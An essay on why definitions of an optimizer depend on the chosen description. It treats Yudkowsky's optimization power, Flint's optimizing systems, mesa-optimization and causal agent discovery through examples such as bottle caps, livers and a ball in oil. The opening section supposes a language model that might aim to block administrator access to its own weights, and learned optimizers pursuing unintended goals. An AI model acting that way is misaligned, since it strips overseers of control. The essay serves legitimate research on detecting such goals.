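# How Definitions of an Optimizer Depend on the Chosen Description

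## What makes a definition of optimization depend on a description

In artificial intelligence research and the theory of agents behind it, an optimizer is roughly a thing that steers some part of the world towards a particular kind of outcome. A chess program steers a game towards checkmate, and a job-seeker steers her life towards a salary. Computer science has a narrower and largely uncontroversial sense of the word, in which an optimization algorithm is a program that looks for the input at which a given function is highest or lowest. Optimization is harder to define for physical things whose goals nobody has written down, such as an animal, a firm or a trained neural network. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition is generally accepted and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety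 researcher, called it "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk.

People want a definition of an optimizer mostly for practical reasons. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces a neural network's procedure by adjusting the network's numerical weights until it performs well, and the programmers can barely read the result. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that such a system could run a powerful optimization procedure of its own that its programmers never intended, and that it might optimize for something other than what training rewarded. A developer would like to find this out before releasing the system, either from its code or from its behaviour in tests.

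Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a language model that may or may not have the goal of blocking administrator access to its own weights. A behavioural test infers the goal from what the model does. A mechanistic test looks for the goal in the model's internal states, often with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. Neither test is straightforward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combines the two, notes that an agent that keeps failing at a task may have the goal but lack the ability. Even an exact definition of optimization might not provide a workable way to check a given machine for it, so Dovetail looks for approximate methods as well as a definition.

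But before anyone can apply a definition to a physical thing, someone has to describe the thing, and there is more than one way to do that.

### A ball in a bowl

A very simple system is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Put a ball in a bowl of thick oil, and let x be its horizontal distance in centimetres from the lowest point, with the rim at 10 cm on either side. The drag of the oil is so strong that the ball has no momentum worth mentioning. At each moment it creeps inwards at a speed proportional to its distance from the middle, and if the constant of proportionality is one per second, then dx/dt = −x. The solution is

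x(t) = x₀ e^(−t),

where x₀ is the starting position and t is the time in seconds. A ball that starts right at the edge, at 10 cm, is at 3.7 cm after one second and 1.4 cm after two, and it comes within a millimetre of the middle after about 4.6 seconds.

The state space is the set of all states a system can be in under a given description. Here it is every value of x from −10 to 10. A trajectory is the path that the system follows through that space, so each starting point has its own. The target set contains the states towards which the system tends, for instance all positions within a millimetre of the middle. The basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states from which the system gets there, in this case the whole bowl. (The millimetre matters. If the target were the single point x = 0, the ball would never arrive, because e^(−t) is never exactly zero. Anyone who uses such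 a target has to say whether coming ever closer is good enough.)

A disturbance is outside interference during the process. If someone pushes the ball 3 cm outwards after two seconds, to about 4.4 cm, it reaches the target set at 5.8 seconds instead of 4.6 but still ends up in the same place. A baseline is a situation to compare the outcome with, such as the same ball on a level table, where it would stay put.

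Describing the ball by x alone is already a coarse-graining, a description that treats many detailed states as one. "The ball is at 2 cm" covers every orientation of the ball and every arrangement of the oil's molecules.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to trained software agents with a finite number of states. For a fixed goal, each state leads to exactly one next state, so every state belongs to exactly one basin. Some basins lead to the goal, while others lead to a loop or to a state where the agent gets stuck. A system can therefore tend reliably towards something other than the goal its designers intended.

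### Four kinds of definition

One family of definitions describes optimization in terms of improbably good outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) starts with an agent's preference ordering over outcomes and a measure that gives each set of outcomes a size. He takes the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the actual one and defines optimization power, in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the optimization power is ten bits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a related idea, in which an optimizer with zero power leaves a starting probability distribution unchanged, and one with growing power concentrates the probability where its value function is high.

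Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards some member of a target set from any starting point in a basin of attraction larger than that set, and that keeps this tendency, with the same target set, despite perturbations. The system includes both whatever does the steering and whatever it steers. Flint does not assume that the two can be separated, and so speaks of optimizing systems rather than optimizers.

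*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes a closely related idea from Francis Heylighen, that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations fail to push it out of its basin. The paper applies this idea to Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns hold their shape, and leaves open whether the geometry of the basin is enough to measure goal-directedness in general.

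Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on a system's internal workings, one of two machines that behave identically can count as an optimizer while the other doesn't.

The remaining approach is based on prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, a strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. Dennett counts any system as a genuine believer if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He was defining belief and desire, not optimization, but many people who want to know whether a machine has goals have borrowed the idea. Yudkowsky,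 for example, holds that it makes sense to view something as an optimization process only if doing so shortens one's description of what it will do.

### The five choices that make up a frame

None of these definitions can be applied to the physical ball until somebody has chosen how to describe it. The standard counterexamples, such as a bottle cap that "optimizes" for water staying in the bottle or a liver that "optimizes" for its owner's bank balance, are convincing in large part because of the descriptions chosen for them. The description involves five choices, which together make up a frame. All five already arise for the ball in the bowl.

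- The boundary decides what belongs to the system, and only if it takes in the bowl and the Earth's gravity, and not just the ball, does the system contain what brings the ball to the middle.
- The state variables decide which differences count, so that the ball's positions bunch together as time passes while the molecules that carry off its energy as heat do nothing of the kind.
- The timescale decides how long one watches: in a tenth of a second a ball that starts at 10 cm covers less than a centimetre, and in ten seconds it is within a hundredth of a millimetre of the middle.
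- The disturbances that the system must withstand, its perturbation class, may include a push of 3 cm, which the ball gets over, or a knock that sends it over the rim, which it does not.
- The baseline decides what the outcome counts as an improvement on, since the ball ends up 10 cm from where it would have stayed on a level table and exactly where any other ball in that bowl would have gone.

The definitions depend on these choices to different degrees. Yudkowsky's number depends mostly on the baseline and the state variables, while Flint's definition requires a perturbation class. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the fewest choices because it doesn't refer to the system's effects. It still requires a boundary to determine whether an objective is "within" the system, and a level of detail at which to look for a search inside it.

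The target set is part of the claim being tested, which has the form "in this frame, the system optimizes for that", so it is not on the list. If one could pick any target after the fact, the claim would be empty. *Defining optimization* notes that, for any trajectory, one can insist that the system was optimizing for exactly the outcome it got. A good definition has to rule this out, and fixing a frame is not enough to do so.

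### Frame-dependent and observer-relative

A verdict on whether a system is an optimizer can change with the frame without being a matter of opinion, just as speed can. A passenger who walks at one metre per second towards the front of a train moving at 30 has a speed of one metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. She has no speed independent of a reference frame, but her speed isn't subjective, because everyone who uses the track as the reference gets 31, including people on the train and people who expected a different number. A verdict is frame-dependent if it varies with the frame but all observers who use the same frame agree on it.

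A verdict is observer-relative when it depends on what a particular observer knows, can compute or cares about. For example, a card trick surprises the audience but not the conjurer because they know different things, even though both are watching the same cards from the same moment. Agreeing on the boundary, variables, timescale, disturbances and baseline will not remove this kind of disagreement.

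The two are easy to confuse because a single formula can yield either. For example, suppose we calculate Yudkowsky's bits for a ball that starts at the rim, ranking positions nearer the middle higher and using a uniform measure over the bowl. The fraction of positions at least as good as x is then |x|/10, and after t seconds the ball has t/ln 2 bits, gaining about 1.44 bits per second. It has 6.6 bits when it is a millimetre from the middle. Anyone who accepts that ordering and that measure must accept the 6.6, whether or not they are surprised, so the number is frame-dependent in the same way that a speed is.

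But Yudkowsky also explains the quantity as how surprised you would be by the outcome if you assumed that no optimization process was present. This makes the measure depend on the observer's expectations. A physicist who has solved the equation, and who does not regard gravity and oil as an optimization process, expects the ball to end up in the middle and assigns that outcome about zero bits, while a child who has never seen a bowl may assign it several. Yudkowsky acknowledges this dependence. He also requires that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimization, and calls this requirement "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", since a powerful enough mind could model a human brain as a collection of moving parts and predict it without referring to goals.

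The literature disagrees about whether agency is relative, as speed is, or subjective, as surprise is, and sometimes conflates the two. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a way of describing events, in which the agent is the system whose physical links a given description leaves out. Both papers appear to be closer to the view that agency is relative.

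Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because what counts as wanting something is open to negotiation. They also say that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. But two people can calculate that fit and agree on it once the model is stated, so this part of the argument supports only frame-dependence.

It is harder to tell whether Dennett's account is frame-dependent. He says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that reads him with AI safety in mind, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that there is an objective fact about how well the stance models the system from a given observer's point of view. This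 is frame-dependence if the observer can be specified as part of the frame, but not if the observer brings in knowledge and computing power that no choice of frame would fix.

The difference matters in practice to the developer with an unreadable network. If optimization is frame-dependent, like speed, two laboratories that write down the same five choices should reach the same verdict on the same network, and when they differ they can find out why. If it is observer-relative, like surprise, a network could stop being an optimizer without any change in it, merely because an engineer had learned to follow its code. Both comparisons may also be wrong, and the different descriptions may reflect an underlying property that, like electric charge, has the same value in every frame.

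## Passive objects that pass the tests: bottle caps, livers and balls in bowls

The best-known objections to definitions of an optimizer are ordinary things that meet the definition although hardly anyone would call them optimizers. Most of them count against definitions that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky's measure is the most exact of these, so it is the easiest to check by hand. For an outcome x it is

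OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where OP stands for optimization power, in bits, and P is the probability under the baseline.

The formula does not specify P. In *Optimization*, an essay from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky puts a measure on the possible states, which can be as simple as counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which may describe what one expects before the agent acts, if it does not act, or if it takes some default action. A bottle cap takes no actions, so someone has to decide what the world would look like without its contribution.

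### A bottle cap with ten bits

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to comparisons of this kind. He wanted a definition that would let people identify an unintended optimizer from its code without running it. He considered the proposal that a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did some other random thing. He applied this proposal to the lid of a water bottle, an example he got from Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents.

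Suppose the bottle contains ten molecules of water. A cap keeps all ten in. Without one, each molecule ends up inside with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If we rank outcomes by how many molecules are inside, ten is the best possible result, so the baseline probability of doing at least as well is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and the cap has ten bits of optimization power. A leaky cap that lets one molecule out has about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 equally likely arrangements have nine or more molecules inside. The score also depends on the size of the room. In a bigger room, where a molecule might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the uncapped bottle, a cap that keeps all ten in has about 100 bits.

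Filan thinks the bottle cap optimizes nothing and is just a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay in. He concedes, though, that the cap is not a very compelling objection to Yudkowsky, who also requires that no better description leave out optimization. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads, where saying that the coin wants to land that way adds nothing useful. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals is useful when people cannot predict a system's intermediate steps but can predict a narrow final outcome. For example, it is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. Talk of goals doesn't help with a bottle cap, because "rigid object of a certain shape" already covers everything it does. The cap therefore fails Yudkowsky's extra requirement, although it still scores ten bits.

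Filan is uncomfortable with this solution, because a system that anyone can predict from its source code may still be an optimizer. In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a thing works. Bubbles in boiling water grow, split and die rather like bacteria, but people who know the physics don't treat them as agents. Filan answered with UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, favoring those that could plausibly turn out best. He can understand, down to the physical level, how a machine runs UCB, and can build another, but it still seems to him to be running an optimization algorithm.

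That seems right, but it raises a difficulty for the extra condition. If a simple mechanical description is enough to disqualify the cap, then the text of UCB, which is a short program, seems to disqualify UCB too, at least for someone who can work out what the program will do.

### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's other example is his own liver. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, so the liver makes his bank balance far higher. If a person with no working liver had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with as much money, the liver would have about ten bits, the same as the cap.

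The liver also does well by a stricter standard. Filan finds it hard to imagine anything his liver could do, given how the rest of his body works, that would make him much richer. The liver is also complicated, so there is no short description of it as a mere object that would rule it out. He still thinks it is wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance. He considers it more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, even though he regards this as a less precise account of its behaviour.

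Several people tried to repair the definition. One suggested keeping the comparison but using it only to claim that the liver is "downstream from" an optimizer of income, not that it is one. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

Another suggestion was to look at the intermediate steps in the causal chain. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so it is better described as a health optimizer. But it affects health only through blood chemistry, and blood chemistry only through particular reactions. Applied repeatedly, this reasoning makes every object a maximizer of exactly the physical effects it has. The commenter who proposed it saw this problem and wanted to penalise complicated targets, measuring complexity in the observer's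 own concepts. "Health" is a simple target for most people, but a medical scientist may find the list of the liver's chemical tasks nearly as simple and more accurate. The verdict would then depend on the observer, since a layperson and a medical scientist could watch the same liver in the same frame and disagree about what it optimizes.

It may be better to leave the baseline alone and add a perturbation. Suppose the owner takes out an insurance policy that pays ten million if his liver fails. A failing liver would now make him richer, but his liver goes on working as before. It raised his balance only because healthy people usually earn more, and it can't respond when that stops being true. One of Filan's readers similarly observed that the liver senses the blood and not the bank account. If the perturbation class includes the policy, the liver no longer passes as an optimizer of money,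 though it may still pass as an optimizer of something in the blood.

### A Go player with a better player behind him

The cap and the liver pass the test but shouldn't. Filan describes the opposite error in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The idea comes from a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility. In it, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it. The chip never does anything. Alice seems to be responsible for the shooting, although she could not have avoided it.

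In Filan's version, he is a fairly good Go player who is thinking hard about how to win and choosing moves that make winning more likely. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan starts playing very badly, dies or vanishes. Removing Filan or randomly rearranging his parts would therefore make his side more likely to win. By the comparison, he isn't optimizing for a win and might even be optimizing for a loss.

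In an invented example, Filan wins 80% of such games and Shin would win 99%. Removing Filan raises the chance of a win from 80% to 99%, so in Yudkowsky's terms a win by Filan has a baseline probability of 0.99 and is worth about 0.014 bits. If Shin is absent and random moves would win one game in a million, the same win is worth about 20 bits. Filan has the same thoughts and plays the same moves in both games, and Shin does nothing in either. Raising the number of bits required won't fix this, because a threshold high enough to exclude the bottle cap also excludes Filan when Shin is in the room.

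One commenter accepted the result. If Filan's real goal were for his side to win by any means, then playing on instead of letting Shin play would be a mistake that fairly counts against him. If his goal is to win by himself, or to have fun, he may be optimizing for that very well. The commenter noticed that this reasoning could make every action a perfect success at doing exactly that action, and wanted to allow only goals that are simple in some background language.

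But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. The same commenter imagines a woman who loves paintings and has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has given her excellent evidence that the button creates paintings, but it destroys them. She presses it regularly. To avoid concluding that she wants paintings destroyed, we have to judge her by what was likely given her evidence. That requires a probability distribution. If we use the same one for all agents, those who start from different assumptions will look silly. If we use the agent's own, we have to find out what the agent believes before working out what it optimizes for. Nobody has a general method for doing that.

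### Absent, scrambled or replaced

All three verdicts depend on what replaces the system in the comparison. Removing the cap or crushing it into a lump of plastic lets the water out, but swapping it for another cap makes no difference. Compared with another cap, the cap has zero bits, because ten molecules in the bottle are exactly what one would expect. Filan's liver likewise drops to about zero if the alternative is a healthy liver from a donor. Removing or scrambling the Go player brings in Shin, but the player regains his 20 bits if the baseline replaces him with a random player and has no backup.

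Using a replacement as the baseline deals with both the cap and the liver, but it also gives a chess program zero bits when the replacement is an equally good chess program. We could instead replace the system with something typical of its kind, but the number would then depend on which kind we chose. Yudkowsky describes a version of this problem among people who judge machines. They start from what they find obvious, so they may give almost no credit for a solution that no chimpanzee could find. In 2008 he thought this was one reason so many people said AI had made no progress at all.

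A critic in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a uniform count of all possible states of the world does not reflect this difference. A better default distribution would, but writing it down requires already knowing which things are hard to bring about, which is close to what the measure was supposed to establish.

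Demski has a more specific objection, to the random baseline in Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power. Yudkowsky had imagined a friend driving him through a strange city to catch a flight. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, one compares the drive with one that turns at random at every junction. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and no other route is as quick, a random driver does as well with probability 1 in 59,049, so the friend has nearly 16 bits of optimization power. Demski points out that Yudkowsky does not expect a random drive. He expects to be on time whichever way they turn, because he believes that his friend knows the city. Measured against that expectation, arriving on time shows about zero bits of optimization.

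Getting from the honest expectation to the random driver requires forgetting the friend's competence while keeping the roads, the car and the traffic as they are. People often find this easy. Demski suspects that any written procedure for it would need an "agency detector", because one must separate the agent from its surroundings before selectively forgetting it. If so, one could use the measure to confirm that a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents in the first place. This is a serious limitation for a developer who cannot interpret her network, since she does not know which part of it, if any, to leave out of the comparison.

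One answer is to compare the actual trajectory with an average over every trajectory the system could have taken. That average includes the suspected optimizer's effects, but they barely change it as long as most trajectories don't get nearly as far up the preference ordering as the actual one. This avoids the circularity, but it requires a measure over all possible trajectories, which is itself a baseline. The person who proposed the method accepts this need for a baseline, arguing that optimization is meaningful only relative to some other expectation.

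### Flint's verdicts

Flint's definition, with its basin and smaller target set, does without this kind of comparison.

The capped bottle fails Flint's test. Flint treats the bottle, cap and water as the system, and both the basin and the target set consist of the arrangements with all the water inside. The system therefore doesn't move from a larger set of arrangements to a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, which stays in one piece but doesn't tend toward any particular state.

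One commenter thought the example was a cap with water in it, and objected that the water would evaporate. Such a cap ends up dry from a wide range of starting states. Flint replied that he had meant a cap on a bottle, but he agreed that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one central spot would be an optimizing system. The dry cap is less clear, because it converges only if the description leaves out the vapour, which spreads into far more arrangements than the water started with. Flint uses similar reasoning to argue that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because the disordered states it tends towards already make up almost all possible states.

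A better objection to Flint's treatment of the bottle cap involves a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which does not try to restore the position once anything disturbs it. Its basin and target set coincide, as the bottle's do, but few people would put it in the same class as a bottle cap. Flint could perhaps distinguish the two, but only by changing the description of the system. If the state space also included threats to the pieces, such as a cat approaching the table, the AI would move the system from many threatened states to a few safe ones, which a bottle cap never does.

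Flint declines to say whether a person's liver is an optimizer. A person who is trying to make money, together with the economy around her, is an optimizing system, and her liver is necessary for it. He doesn't think one can ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing, any more than one can ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan was not satisfied, because he had asked whether his liver was an optimizer *of his income*, and he thinks it plainly isn't. He is happy to call a liver an optimizer, since it keeps various things in the body stable. Flint's approach can't answer Filan's question because it assigns a target to the whole system and none to its parts.

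The Go player example raises the same difficulty. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right result for him, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. Under that definition, the room does tend towards a win for his side. But with Shin waiting, it would do so even if the person at the board were hopeless, so we learn very little about Filan from this result.

The ball in a valley passes, since it still reaches the bottom if someone moves it or changes its speed. Flint calls this a weak degree of optimization because the ball withstands so few kinds of disturbance (it would stop rolling if it were turned into a cube), and he regards the difference between optimizing and not optimizing as gradual. Another commenter, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asked whether a galaxy with a large black hole added at its centre now optimizes for having a really big black hole there. If matter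 keeps falling in from many different starting arrangements, it is hard to see how Flint could count the ball as optimizing but not the galaxy. He could add a disturbance that removes the black hole, which the galaxy might never replace, but the ball would also fail if its valley were removed.

Some people accept such cases. Dovetail says in *Defining optimization* that it tends to "bite this bullet" and count anything with an attractor, which is roughly Flint's target set, as an optimizer, though it considers agents the more interesting class. This is consistent, and it is probably the best response to the ball and the galaxy. But a developer who learns that her network is an optimizer then learns only that it has something in common with a ball in a bowl, and she still needs a definition of an agent to answer the question she cares about. Accepting these cases also doesn't settle the bottle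 cap, which *Defining optimization* still lists as a difficult case. The cap greatly reduces the number of states the water can reach, but people don't usually think of either the cap or the closed bottle as optimizing.

In each case below, the physical process can stay as it is while a different choice reverses the verdict.

| Counterexample | Choice it exploits | Change that reverses the verdict |
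|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap, with ten bits | Baseline: no cap | Compare it with another intact cap, which leaves zero bits |
| Liver as an optimizer of the bank balance | Baseline: no liver | Compare it with a donor's healthy liver, or add a disturbance that makes illness profitable |
| Go player with a master behind him | Baseline: the player goes, the backup stays | Leave the backup out of the baseline and replace the player with a random one |
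| Open cap from which water evaporates | Boundary: the vapour is outside the system | Include the vapour, which spreads over more arrangements |
| AI that guards a chess position | State variables: only the pieces count | Include the things that threaten the pieces |
| Ball in a valley | Disturbances: only changes of position and speed | Include changes to the ball's shape |
| Galaxy with a central black hole | Disturbances: none that affect the black hole | Include its removal |

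## The choice of state variables and level of detail

Flint's definition avoids asking what would have happened without the system, but it relies on another comparison, between the size of the basin of attraction and the size of the target set. One way to express this comparison is the number of bits by which the system narrows things down:

log₂(size of basin / size of target).

For the ball in oil, the basin is 20 cm wide and the target set is 2 mm wide, so the ratio is 100 and the score is about 6.6 bits. Both sizes depend on what the description records.

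### Variables that settle by themselves

One of Flint's readers noticed that anyone can raise this number by adding variables. Suppose a system has 1,024 possible states, all of them in the basin, and a single target state. It scores ten bits. Now add m dummy bits to the description and let the dynamics reset them to zero at every step. Each old state becomes 2ᵐ states, so the basin grows to 1,024 × 2ᵐ. The target is still one state, the old one with all the dummy bits at zero, and the score is

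log₂(1,024 × 2ᵐ / 1) = 10 + m.

With a thousand dummy bits the score rises from 10 to 1,010, although nothing physical has changed.

Excluding bits that correspond to nothing would not solve the problem, because plenty of real things also settle by themselves. The capped bottle's basin and target set coincide until we add a bit that records whether the surface of the water is rippling. Ripples die away, so the bottle then goes from "all the water inside, rippling or calm" to "all the water inside and calm", which is half as many states. Because it does so again if someone shakes it, the bottle now passes as an optimizing system for calm water.

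This trick only works if the target also restricts the new variable. If the target is "all the water inside, rippling or not", the extra bit doubles both sizes and the ratio stays at one. Choosing this looser target is a reasonable way to resist padding, but Flint's definition gives no reason to prefer it, and the bottle does tend towards the stricter one.

Using as few variables as possible can also hide real differences between systems. Another reader imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a special cap that lets water molecules in but never out. If the states describe only the arrangement of water inside the bottle, the special cap and an ordinary cap behave identically, and both bottles fail the test. If the states also include molecules elsewhere in the room, the bottle with the special cap eventually collects all of them and passes, while the ordinary one still fails.

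### Changing the coordinates

We can also keep all the states and change only the numbers that label them. For the ball on one side of the bowl, x is greater than 0 and at most 10, and dx/dt = −x as before. Two balls that start at 1 cm and 10 cm are 9 cm apart. After one second they are at 0.37 cm and 3.68 cm, which is 3.3 cm apart. The distance between any two balls shrinks by the factor e^(−t).

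Now label the same positions by y = ln x. Then

dy/dt = (1/x)(dx/dt) = −1.

The two balls start at y = 0 and y = 2.30, and after a second they are at −1 and 1.30, still 2.30 apart. In this description, the whole range of positions moves at a constant speed without shrinking. With z = 1/x, the equation becomes dz/dt = z, and distances grow. Converting between these descriptions loses no information.

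The ratio of basin to target also depends on the choice of variable. In x, the positions up to 10 cm have a length of 10 and those up to a millimetre have a length of 0.1, so the ratio is 100. In y, both sets extend to minus infinity, so both are infinitely long and their ratio is undefined. Counting the points doesn't help, because multiplying by 100 pairs every point between 0 and 0.1 with exactly one point between 0 and 10, which makes the two sets equally large.

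In an infinite space, "smaller" has no definite meaning without a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set so that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up. Counting the states of a finite space is also a measure, and it gives every state the same weight, which is why the dummy bits can inflate the score. A probability distribution is a measure with a total of one. This keeps the sizes finite, but the score still depends on which distribution is chosen. Suppose the ball starts somewhere between 0.001 cm and 10 cm. If every centimetre is equally likely, the positions up to 0.1 cm have a probability of about 1%, which gives 6.7 bits. If every factor of ten is equally likely, those positions cover two of the four factors of ten and have a probability of one half, which gives one bit.

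Definitions based on entropy also depend on this choice, because differential entropy, the usual formula for a continuous variable, depends on the coordinates. If the ball's starting position is spread evenly over one side of the bowl, its entropy falls by 1.44 bits per second in x and stays constant in y. Relative entropy removes this dependence, but it compares the distribution with a reference that someone has to choose.

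However, y is an unfair example because it sends the middle of the bowl to minus infinity, leaving no point for the ball to converge to. A smooth coordinate that covers the whole bowl, including the middle, cannot stop the ball from converging there, although it can still change how large the basin is compared with the target. The ball's tendency towards the middle therefore seems to depend less on the choice of coordinate than any number of bits does.

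### Why convergence needs a loss of detail

Physics does have a measure that stays the same when the coordinates change. The complete state of a classical system consists of the position and momentum of every particle, and phase space is the space of all such states. Changing the position coordinates requires a matching change to the momenta, and the effects of the two changes on volume cancel, so a set of states keeps the same volume in phase space.

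Unfortunately, nothing isolated converges by this measure. According to Liouville's theorem, an isolated classical system carries any set of starting states into a set of exactly the same volume. With one position q, one momentum p and the energy written as a function H of both, the laws of motion are dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. The rate at which a small region of phase space expands is

∂/∂q(dq/dt) + ∂/∂p(dp/dt) = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0.

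If the region stretches in one direction, it must narrow in another. An isolated system described in full detail therefore can't move from a basin of finite volume into a target set of smaller volume.

Two balls that start at 3 cm and 7 cm end up in practically the same place, but they stir the oil differently, so the difference between their starting points survives in the motion of the oil's molecules. The convergence appears only if we leave the oil out of the system or merge all the detailed states that share the same x.

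Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed. For a computer that is solving a problem, he takes the states to be the physical configurations of its atoms, so as not to study a passive part in isolation. One reader objected that no closed physical system would then qualify as an optimizing system, and gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of dirt and air. The growing mushroom looks as much like an optimizing system as Flint's growing tree, yet the entropy in the box rises. Flint considers stipulating an outside power source, which is reasonable, but a system with one is no longer isolated.

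Whether a system counts as an optimizer can depend on which states the description merges. For example, if one end of an insulated metal bar is heated, the bar's temperature evens out. If the description records the temperature at each point, the bar moves from a huge variety of temperature profiles to a uniform one, and does so again if someone reheats an end. By Flint's test, the bar is then an optimizing system for even temperature.

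A crude model divides the bar's heat into 100 packets, each in the left or right half. The target is a roughly even split, with 35 to 65 packets on the left. If the description records only the number of packets on the left, there are 101 states, 31 of them in the target, and the bar scores 1.7 bits. If it records where each packet is, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 99.8% of them in the target, and the bar scores 0.003 bits. A real bar has vastly more ways to distribute its energy, and in nearly all of them a thermometer would measure no difference between the halves.

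The second law of thermodynamics works in the same way. The entropy of a coarse state is the logarithm of the number of detailed states merged in it, and isolated systems tend towards coarse states that merge more of them. This looks like powerful optimization if we count temperature profiles, and one of Flint's readers suggested that the second law might be the true optimizer in the metal bar. But the target contains almost all the detailed states, as Flint points out for the universe. Another reader replied that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer, but this confuses the share of starting states that reach the target with the share that were already in it.

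Flint uses a billiard table as an example of a system that is not optimizing. The balls bounce around and eventually stop, but if someone moves one of them before that, they stop in a different arrangement. Flint concludes that there is no target set to which the table returns. This holds only if the target set is defined by where the balls stop. Suppose instead that the description records only whether each of ten balls is moving. The table then has 1,024 possible states and tends towards the one in which all ten balls are at rest. It returns to that state after any ordinary nudge, and it scores ten bits. "All the balls at rest" is also a valid target set in a fuller description that includes both positions and speeds.

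### Finding agents by changing the world

These difficulties arise from comparing sizes, so a test that doesn't compare sizes might avoid them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. The bottle cap presumably fails the test for the same reason.

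Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It makes a decision D to go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse's position X matches its decision with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The last variable, U, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 and choosing left with probability 0.3, so the mouse chooses right.

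The experimenter now intervenes on mechanisms, the rules by which each variable depends on its causes. Placing the mouse on the left once changes only a value. If the experimenter instead changes a mechanism so that the cheese is usually on the left, and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this, the mouse starts to head left. The mouse also switches direction if the ice is changed so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

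The mouse therefore responds to both the ice and the cheese. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same everywhere. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on any further consequence of getting it, though the response disappears if the mouse's decisions no longer affect anything. The method classifies D as a decision, U as a utility (something the agent values in itself), and X as neither.

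Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the right classification under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. But they say the classification is frame-dependent, meaning that it is meaningful only relative to the variables in the model. If the model omits a utility, the utility's direct causes count as utilities, and if it omits a decision, the decision's direct effects count as decisions. With only D and X in the model, the mouse's position counts as its goal, and the mouse seems to want to be on the right. With only X and U, its position counts as its decision. All three models describe the same mouse, ice and cheese, but in the full model the mouse's position is neither a goal nor a decision.

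Some causal facts depend less on which variables the model includes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose output depends on whether the person in a picture is young. In a model with no other features, youth has only a direct effect. If the model includes grey hair and glasses, part of the effect passes through them, and if it includes every relevant visible feature, no direct effect remains. The total effect is the same in all three models. Similarly, how often the mouse ends up on the left after someone moves the cheese does not depend on whether the model mentions its decision. The division into goals, means and decisions, however, does depend on what else the model includes.

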